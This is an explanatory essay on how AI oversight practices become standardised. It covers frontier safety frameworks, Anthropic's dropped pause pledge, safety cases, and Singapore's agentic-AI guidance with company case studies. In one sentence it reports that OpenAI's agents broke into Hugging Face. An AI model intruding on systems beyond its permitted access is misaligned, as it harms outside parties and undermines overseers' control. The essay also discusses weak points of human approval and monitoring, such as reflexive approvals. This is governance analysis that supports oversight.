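# How AI oversight practices become settled and standardised over time

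## What does it mean for an oversight practice to be settled?

AI oversight practices are repeatable ways for people or institutions to watch, limit, check or stop an AI system. Some are technical, such as a log that records everything a system does. Others are organisational, such as a company rule that staff may not release a model until a safety team has tested it. Most practices start as an experiment in one firm or laboratory. A few spread until professionals expect them of one another, and some of those are eventually written into formal standards and law. People in the field tend to call a practice "settled", "accepted" or "best practice" at some point in this process, but they can mean quite different things by these terms.

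### The basic terms

A restaurant kitchen can supply an everyday example of each of the terms that follow.

Oversight means watching someone or something act while holding the power to correct or stop it. A head chef who tastes dishes before they go out is exercising oversight, rather than only observing, because the chef can send a dish back.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out tasks of several steps, use tools and interact with its environment, with relatively little human intervention. For example, a program that reads a kitchen's stock list, compares suppliers' prices and places the order is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only suggests a shopping list.

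A practice is something people do repeatedly in roughly the same way, such as writing the date on every container that goes into the fridge. It can exist for years without anyone writing it down. Once someone writes it down as advice, it becomes a guideline, such as a food agency's recommendation to keep the fridge at 5°C or below. A framework organises many such recommendations, as a trade association's food-safety manual does with chapters on buying, storing, cooking and serving. A restaurant can usually choose whether to follow it.

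A standard is more formal. ISO 22000, an international standard for managing food safety, went through an agreed procedure before a recognised body approved it, and an outside auditor can check a kitchen against it. A restaurant must follow a regulation whether or not it wants to. European Union hygiene law requires food businesses to have procedures for controlling hazards, and an inspector can act against a kitchen that has none. Electropedia's *regulation* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a regulation as a set of binding legislative rules that an authority has adopted.

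Labels such as "standard" and "code of practice" overlap. Electropedia's *normative document* (2013) defines an umbrella term that covers standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute HZN, describes a code of practice as a document that recommends practices or procedures and may or may not be a standard. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to how much it requires. Its verbs are a better guide, since by the convention in Electropedia's *provision* (2013), "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement. Even then, a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only organisations that choose to claim conformity or that a contract or law requires to comply.

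### Use, evidence and formal status

"Settled" can refer to how many organisations use a practice, how good the evidence is that it works, or its formal status, meaning which body has approved it in writing and with what legal effect. These three often don't rise together, as a well-documented case from German IT security shows.

Several German and European laws require companies to secure their systems in line with the "state of the art", or at least to take it into account, but none of them defines the term. TeleTrusT, the German association for IT security, set up a task force in 2015 to fill the gap with a guide. The guide has no legal force, but *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that people widely treat the guide as an industry standard and that auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities frequently refer to it.

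A practice can also have official approval without outsiders being able to tell how good the evidence behind it is. German law allows the operators of critical infrastructure to propose a security standard for their own sector, which the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then approves or rejects. The BSI approved the first such standard, for water and sanitation, in August 2017. TeleTrusT's guide (2023) points out that it remains unclear which criteria the sector used to choose the measures and which the BSI used to approve them. The legal scholar Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* that industry associations have an interest in winning approval for whatever they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

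How widely a security measure is used may also not match the evidence for it. TeleTrusT's method shows this by scoring each measure separately for recognition by experts and proof in practice. Reviewers choose one of three answers to each question and must justify their choice. The method then plots the average scores on a diagram, with recognition on one axis and proof on the other. A new research technique can score high on recognition even though nobody has tested its effect in practice. A product that attackers have compromised, or that its maker no longer supports, may still be on sale and in use after experts have lost confidence in it.

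TeleTrusT's scores are carefully collected professional opinion, which is much better than no evidence but much weaker than a trial. Security experts rate the measures anonymously and a panel discusses the results, so "proof in practice" is an expert judgement about a measure's record rather than a count of the attacks it stopped. The guide also assumes that each measure suits its purpose, and leaves the reader to validate it in the individual case.

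### What ISO/IEC Guide 2 requires of a standard

The most widely shared definitions of these terms come from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that the IEC publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, ISO (2004), passed its latest periodic review in February 2026. Electropedia reproduces the guide's wording.

Electropedia's *standard* (2013) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for common and repeated use, and aims to achieve the best possible degree of order in a given context. TeleTrusT's guide does not meet this definition, even if auditors call it a standard, because an industry association published it on its own authority.

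That definition covers only procedure and purpose. Evidence appears only in a note, which adds that standards "should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Under the convention about verbs, "should" makes this a recommendation. The 1976 edition of the Guide (ISO, 1976) included the same basis in the definition itself, so a document without it did not count as a standard. Today, if a committee agreed on a practice for which the evidence is weak and a recognised body approved the text, the result would still be a standard.

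Consensus is also a weaker condition than it sounds. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) describes general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that unanimity is unnecessary. A participant who raises doubts once and then drops them does not block consensus, and neither does an organisation that never came to the meeting. Consensus is therefore better evidence of who was willing to tolerate a text than of whether the text is right.

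The Guide's definition of "state of the art" does mention evidence. Electropedia's *state of the art* (2013) gives it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the relevant consolidated findings of "science, technology and experience". The definition therefore treats experience as a source in its own right, alongside science. This matters a lot in a young field, where practitioners will have run a new kind of system for months before anyone completes a controlled study of it. But the findings must be "consolidated", so someone still has to gather one engineer's experience of a good year with a method, compare it with what happened elsewhere and find that it holds up. The Guide does not specify how much experience is enough, or what to do when experience and research disagree.

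Another term, "acknowledged rule of technology", links formal status to professional opinion. Electropedia defines it as a technical provision that a majority of representative experts accept as reflecting the state of the art. The Guide presumes that a document is such a rule "at the time of its approval" if the interested parties wrote it together by consultation and consensus. This means nobody has to poll the experts, but the presumption doesn't cover whether they would still agree five years later.

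### The three levels of the Kalkar decision

German law has its own scale for the maturity of a technical measure. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court described three formulas by which a legislature can tie a legal duty to a technical field that keeps changing. The case arose from a permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and a higher administrative court doubted that parliament could leave so much unspecified about such a dangerous technology. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act.

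The least demanding formula refers to the *generally accepted rules of technology*. Under it, an authority or court only has to find out what most practitioners think. Schmitz adds that a measure at this level must have proved itself in practice, though it need not be the best available, and that German lawyers presume that published technical norms qualify unless someone shows otherwise. An operator under such a law can do what competent colleagues do and follow the norm. The drawback, according to the judges, is that majority opinion lags behind developing technology.

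A law can instead demand the *state of the art*, which a measure can meet without being generally recognised or confirmed in practice. TeleTrusT summarises this as the best-performing measure on the market for achieving the law's objective, so an operator may have to adopt something most competitors have not yet bought. The operator's budget does not change what the state of the art is, although many laws add a separate proportionality test that takes cost into account. Authorities and courts find the relevant facts harder to establish under this formula and, as Schmitz says, have to enter into disputes among technicians.

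The judgment makes the amount of practical testing needed at the middle level sound clearer than it is. Germany's emissions law, which Schmitz cites, gives special weight to comparable processes that have already proved themselves in operation. The BSI also looks to success in practice, and holds that the state of the art cannot be described generally and conclusively because the necessary measures differ from case to case. TeleTrusT's guide is not quite consistent, because it says that a measure reaches the state of the art on entering the market, but a later checklist includes successful testing in practice.

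The most demanding formula is the *state of science and technology*, used in the Atomic Energy Act. According to Schmitz, it covers the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not the resulting precaution is technically feasible or available. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but no one can yet build it, it follows that the plant does not get its licence. The judges accepted that a remote possibility of damage always remains, so they did not require zero risk, but they held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as its consequences grow more serious.

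The judges reasoned that writing the required measures into the statute as rigid rules would hold back both technical development and adequate protection. They accepted some legal uncertainty to avoid this, and acknowledged that authorities and courts have to make up the "regulatory deficit" that the legislature leaves.

The Kalkar levels show how a law can base formal status on use or evidence. A law that refers to generally accepted rules gives legal force to whatever most practitioners do and approve of, while one that refers to the state of science gives it to the best current evidence, even if nobody has acted on that evidence yet. Neither law needs to cite a standard. Electropedia's *reference to standards* (2013) allows a regulation to cite particular standards instead of spelling out details, or to refer only generally to the state of the art or to acknowledged rules of technology.

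Guide 2 treats an acknowledged rule as reflecting the state of the art, while German law places generally accepted rules one level below it. A company that follows a published standard may therefore meet the state of the art under Guide 2 but fall behind it under German law.

### A worked example: a person approves an agent's consequential actions

The kitchen's ordering agent reads price lists and fills a basket without asking anyone, but the software holds its payment and shows the manager the supplier, the goods and the sum. The agent continues only after the manager approves, refuses or changes the order. "Consequential" actions are those that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

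Use of the practice has spread well beyond its first trials but is probably not yet established. Makers of coding agents commonly ship their products with a prompt that asks the user before the agent runs a command. These prompts show only that the practice is available, since users can often switch them off or grant permission in advance. Organisations also differ on which actions count as "consequential" and on what they show the approver, so the practice has no agreed form. The World Internet Conference provides some indirect evidence on governments, having assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements under an indicator that combines risk mitigation, permission constraints and control over deployment. That indicator is broader than human approval and measures the preparedness of countries, so it doesn't show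 how many companies require a person's approval.

The practice places lower on evidence. There are decent reasons to expect approval to help, since businesses have long asked for a second signature on large payments. Someone would still need to show that approvers catch harmful actions, and that they keep catching them after several hundred harmless requests, when approving may have become a reflex. A log of approvals cannot show this, because attentive and inattentive managers leave much the same log. On TeleTrusT's diagram, the practice would probably score fairly well for recognition by experts and noticeably worse for proof in practice.

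The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category it defines by what a system is for. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively, but for most systems the Act does not require a person to approve each important action. Such approval is one possible way to meet the requirement. Standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standards bodies, to write one on human oversight, which was still in development in May 2026. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

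Under the Kalkar levels, approval by a person is hard to describe as a generally accepted rule, because it has no agreed form. It is a candidate for the state of the art because it is on the market, but that level requires the *most effective* measure on the market. A spending limit that the agent cannot exceed might protect the restaurant better than approval by a tired manager.

### Movement in both directions

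TeleTrusT describes a typical life cycle in which a measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes one of the generally accepted rules as it spreads and gains recognition. If it later loses that recognition, companies should stop using it.

A practice does not move through these stages automatically, and it can be rejected at several points. TeleTrusT's panel turns down contributions that fall short of its quality requirements, and the Commission reviews each finished standard against the AI Act before deciding whether to cite it. A standard accepted in one setting may also be unsuitable in another. ISO/IEC 42001 has full formal status as an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked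 for a new standard. The order of the stages can also be reversed. European lawmakers wrote the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems into the AI Act before CEN and CENELEC had finished the standard that would explain it.

Practices can also become less settled. TeleTrusT warns that recognition of even tried and standardised measures can change quickly, and it aims to publish a new version of its guide every two years. The Kalkar judges similarly expected that parliament might have to re-examine its original decision if unforeseen developments called it into question. Formal status is usually the slowest of the three to change. Experts can abandon a measure within weeks of a successful attack on it, but a contract that names an older edition of a guide still requires the measure until someone amends the contract.

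## How does a practice spread before any standard exists?

Frontier safety frameworks spread to twelve companies, and from there into law, before any standards body had set a standard for them. In such a framework, a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them.

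### The first policy and its copies

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea for these policies came from METR itself, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, piloted the first policy in September 2023.

Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments. For example, if tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above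 largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew what such models could do.

Anthropic also wanted other companies to adopt similar policies, and hoped these would become voluntary industry standards or influence legislation. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), and Google DeepMind had its own framework by May 2024.

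In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Under *mimetic* pressure, organisations that don't know what works copy a peer that looks successful. *Normative* pressure comes through professions, whose members train together, read the same work and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and from anyone else an organisation depends on, such as a large customer, and it can be informal. A practice can spread under any of these pressures whether or not it works, and DiMaggio and Powell thought that organisations could become more alike without becoming more efficient. Wide use of a practice is therefore weak evidence that it is any good.

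The first copies look mimetic. No law required them, and nobody had an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities, so a rival's published document was a convenient model. Anthropic claims the credit and has an interest in doing so, but the blogger thezvi accepts the claim in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that is otherwise critical of the company. However, METR had introduced the idea from outside, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have drawn on METR as much as on Anthropic, which would make the pressure partly normative. The dates alone can't distinguish the two influences. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects smaller firms to treat the leading firms' practices as a benchmark because of the leaders' resources and market share. The forecast is plausible, but Ball doesn't count the firms that did so.

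### What the Seoul commitments added

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only three of them had already released detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that August. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable without safeguards, and identify and apply those safeguards. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025.

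Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that six of the other eight had published none (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

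The number of policies rose from three to twelve in nineteen months, which suggests that a public promise persuaded companies that Anthropic's example had not. A promise made at an intergovernmental summit is a mild form of coercive pressure, because officials and journalists can ask about it later. That pressure was not enough for two in five signatories, which still had no such framework ten months after the Paris deadline. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, because the EU was already drafting a code that included the same kind of document and companies could anticipate the law. Pistillo also reports that seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments, including one to define baselines for safety risk.

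### What the twelve policies have in common

METR breaks the policies down into nine elements. All twelve policies contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often to run evaluations, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to full elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough to bring out everything it can do, so that a weak test doesn't make it look harmless. Six of the twelve policies contain all nine elements.

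More companies therefore adopted the format than adopted its most demanding parts. A company can easily plan to update its policy, but it could lose its place in the market by promising to halt development. The counts also show only whether an element is present. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than on catastrophe, yet it counts as one policy, just like Anthropic's.

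Even the leading companies' frameworks diverged in content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the number of capability levels to two and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies, while Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation.

METR's comparisons probably helped the format spread, because anyone drafting a policy could look up what others had included. METR's *Published company policies* also offers example drafts and help for developers who want to write a framework. METR describes the drafts as illustrative and says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. It still exerts the clearest normative pressure in this history, because it introduced the idea, catalogues the resulting policies and supplies a template.

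### From company policy to law

Coercive pressure came last, and lawmakers took much of its content from the companies it would bind. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, finished in 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must have a framework much like the ones companies had already written. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level, so a provider always has another trigger ahead of it.

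California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer has to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds. The law lets the state enforce the company's own framework but sets no safety level that the models must meet. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to create and publish such frameworks. The legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

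In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI writes in the framework that it also draws on emerging risk-management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too, so both companies keep one document for the law and another for their wider policy. A company that must comply with whatever it publishes has some reason to keep its boldest promises out of the legal document, though neither company gives this as its motive.

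There is little evidence that customer demand has helped spread these AI safety frameworks. Buyers of IT security refer to TeleTrusT's guide, but the AI frameworks mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which a business buying a chatbot is unlikely to ask about. Such a buyer might be more interested in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| Step | Capability thresholds | Evaluations | Security measures | What was weak or weakened |
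|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Detailed for the nearest levels | Tests specified in advance | Specific controls for each level | Later levels largely undefined |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Each company assesses its own models | Each company chooses its safeguards | Eight of twenty signatories had no such framework by December 2025 |
| Twelve company policies, December 2025 | In nine | Timing in nine, full elicitation in seven | Weight security in eleven | Only eight have conditions for halting development |
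| EU code of practice, 2025 | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached | Required | Required | Providers may decline to sign |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developer publishes its own | Developer describes its method | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | No required level of safety |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Kept, with the strictest responses now recommendations to the industry | Regular public risk reports | ASL-3 protections kept | Pledge to pause dropped |

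### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic had been loosening its policy for some time. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far from a threshold. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had been rushing through frequent evaluations instead of improving them. In May 2025, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was convenient, since the change eased the security requirement in the same month that Anthropic first activated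 ASL-3.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause, tied to safeguards that would keep risk at an acceptable level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

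Anthropic gives several reasons. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

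These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and a pause would have little influence on anyone else. Both conditions are plausible but hard to check from outside. Every developer can make the same argument at any time, since there is nearly always a rival who would continue, and if they all accepted it, none would pause.

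Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and the promise lapses once it believes it has lost that lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will delay until it matches them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

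Thezvi replies that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had already answered this kind of objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post says this was no accident, because Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself.

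These accounts are compatible. The text allowed for revision, and some staff may well have described it as binding. A public commitment restrains a company only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the company, and the company's board can rewrite this one. METR lists nine versions of it in less than three years.

Companies can pause without a pledge. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, and Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It now proposes shared capability limits that a company's models could pass only after the company proves its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic has made a similar diagnosis,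 that setting a voluntary example stops working once safety becomes expensive. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases, a practice from other industries

The safety case reached AI by a different route. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone writing one for a railway would start with a claim, such as that a train will always stop before a red signal, break it down into smaller claims about brakes, track and drivers, and explain why the evidence for each supports the whole. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Carmakers, healthcare and the managers of high-rise buildings are among those who adopted them later.

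In 2024, researchers began to adapt the method to frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks. The pressure was mainly normative, since researchers brought in a method that another profession already respected. Pistillo wants developers to commit to a safety case at each milestone and use its conclusions to update their framework. Anthropic's policy has moved some way towards this. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic no longer lists controls for each future level but asks the developer for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

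The method makes the developer show that the system is safe, rather than making critics show that it is dangerous, and this transfers well. So does the developer's freedom to choose safeguards, which suits a field where any fixed list soon goes out of date.

Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the safety case method was lost when it spread to AI. In established industries, engineers start the safety case with the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases focus on the moment of release and amount to a report that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues also find a template for cyber risks that uses test evidence to support the claim that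 a model poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

They believe that closer work with safety engineers would fix much of this, and it probably would supply the missing arguments. A harder problem is that nobody has a theory of why a large model behaves as it does that is as good as the engineers' theory of why a turbine blade holds. An argument about the model's future conduct therefore has to rest more on tests than the authors would like.

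Feakins and colleagues also cite the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who objects that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Safety engineers have long known this problem and call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants.

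### OpenAI's call for safety cases during training

OpenAI called for a requirement of this kind on 28 September 2026, about two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to amount to a full safety case, but doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

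According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the review procedure requires someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. The dissenting report is a sensible answer to Greenblatt's worry, because it gives one person the job of arguing the other side.

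OpenAI asks for the case during training, which also partly answers the complaint about last-minute arguments. But the September guidelines don't cover deployment, either inside the company or to the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By 18 November, OpenAI had widened its approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

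DiMaggio and Powell's pressures don't explain this step very well. OpenAI seems to have acted mainly because its own safeguards had failed, and it used a method that researchers had spent two years adapting. It left out the outside regulator found in Britain's nuclear industry, where the operator writes the safety case and a public regulator decides whether to accept it. At OpenAI, auditors and a board-level safety committee get access to the case, but the leaders who can veto a training run all work for the company that wants to complete it.

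## What do practitioner experience and case studies contribute?

Most organisations that use AI agents did not train the underlying models. Their questions, such as whether an agent may reset a colleague's password without asking an engineer, are more ordinary than those in a frontier safety framework. Controlled studies of such questions take time, and companies are already installing agents, so governments and regulators have started asking these companies what they do. They publish the answers as guidance, along with case studies that briefly describe how one organisation applied a practice.

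### How Singapore collects experience

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, has done this more openly than most. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the risks in advance, keep people accountable, build technical controls, and prepare the people who will use the agents. The framework is voluntary.

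According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA took feedback from government agencies and private companies before the launch. The minister for digital development then announced version 1.0 in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The launch included a request for comments on the text and for case studies. More than 60 companies sent feedback over the next four months, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May. It contains fourteen case studies from companies and public agencies, plus one that IMDA wrote about OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The request is still open, so version 1.5 is also a draft of the next version.

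IMDA lists the main changes at the front of the new version. Its factors for judging how risky an agent is now include the complexity of the system and whether an outside party supplies or operates the agent. IMDA also added ways to check that human approvers are still paying attention, and advice on choosing between types of control. For example, if an agent must never use a certain tool, IMDA recommends blocking the tool in the software rather than writing an instruction that the agent might ignore.

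IMDA does not link individual changes to the feedback behind them, so readers can't tell whether a new recommendation came from an accident, months of engineering work, or a vendor that sells the recommended control. The case studies provide a partial check, because readers can compare the practice in each one with the advice around it.

### Dayos sorts IT requests by risk

Dayos sells Hero, an agent platform that automates office work such as accounting and IT support. It used Hero to build an agent for its own IT help desk and retired its ticketing software within 45 days. Every internal request now goes to the agent first.

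Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

About 60% of requests fall into the lowest tier, which includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms or disputes it, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly. Another 30% are harder problems, such as a failed connection between two systems. The agent investigates these and writes up a proposed fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything happens. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

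The scheme is sensible and easy to copy, but its lowest tier is less safe than Dayos suggests. Dayos argues that mistakes there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. Suppose the agent resets a password for someone impersonating an employee. The company can reset the password again, but it can't take back the files the impostor copied before the next audit. Asking the employee to confirm doesn't help in this case, because the impostor would be the one confirming. It is also unclear why a request for access belongs in the lowest tier and a change to permissions in the highest, since granting access usually means changing someone's permissions.

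IMDA's list of risk factors includes how severe and how reversible an agent's mistakes would be, and IMDA does not name reversibility among the additions for version 1.5. On these points, the case study mostly illustrates the advice. Dayos's third question, whether a person could realistically review the work, would have improved the advice, because a company that plans to rely on human review first needs to know whether anyone could keep up with the agent. The question is not in IMDA's list, so a reader who skips the case study will miss it.

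### Tencent decides when a coding agent must ask

Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. By default it can read files but must ask before editing them, running a command or sending a network request. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. Users can loosen these settings for low-risk work, such as an internal documentation site, to avoid a stream of trivial approval requests.

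Tencent also tries to make each request easier to judge. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. Separate monitoring checks for suspicious commands and can require fresh approval even for something the user has already allowed. For instance, suppose a developer has approved a command that downloads a documentation page. If a later command downloads the same page and also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can stop and ask again.

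IMDA placed this case study in its chapter on accountability, where version 1.5 adds advice on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections, or very quick responses, may mean that people are approving actions without reviewing them.

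Tencent's case study reports neither number. The design it describes should help people stay attentive, but nobody outside Tencent can tell whether it does. A low rejection rate would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that staff approve requests without checking them properly or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could find out which by adding a few requests that ought to be refused to the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

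### What case studies can show

One working example is enough to show that a safeguard is possible, and a company's description of how it built the safeguard makes it harder to argue that it is impractical. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, has described a design that lets an agent run a payroll without seeing anyone's salary. Protected hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent works only with reference numbers and simple flags.

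Case studies also give some idea of the money and time involved. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licensing fees. Cyber Sierra, which makes compliance software, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and reports that a task that took a financial institution in Hong Kong more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. Neither company says how much staff time it spends checking its agent's work, the figure another organisation would most need before copying the safeguards.

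Practitioner experience and case studies are probably most valuable for revealing problems that nobody planned for. Early in development, Cyber Sierra's team noticed that its agent was answering from expired documents, and from old questionnaires that relied on them. The team reorganised the source material so that the agent retrieved only current documents, rather than instructing it to be careful with dates. A committee writing advice from first principles could easily have missed this problem, since each answer would have looked well sourced.

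In October 2025 GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, gave its own developers two coding agents, but only for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this first phase it built central logging and tested its defences with simulated attacks. It also found that approving the agents' requests placed a heavy mental load on developers. They can now choose to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may carry out some commands without asking.

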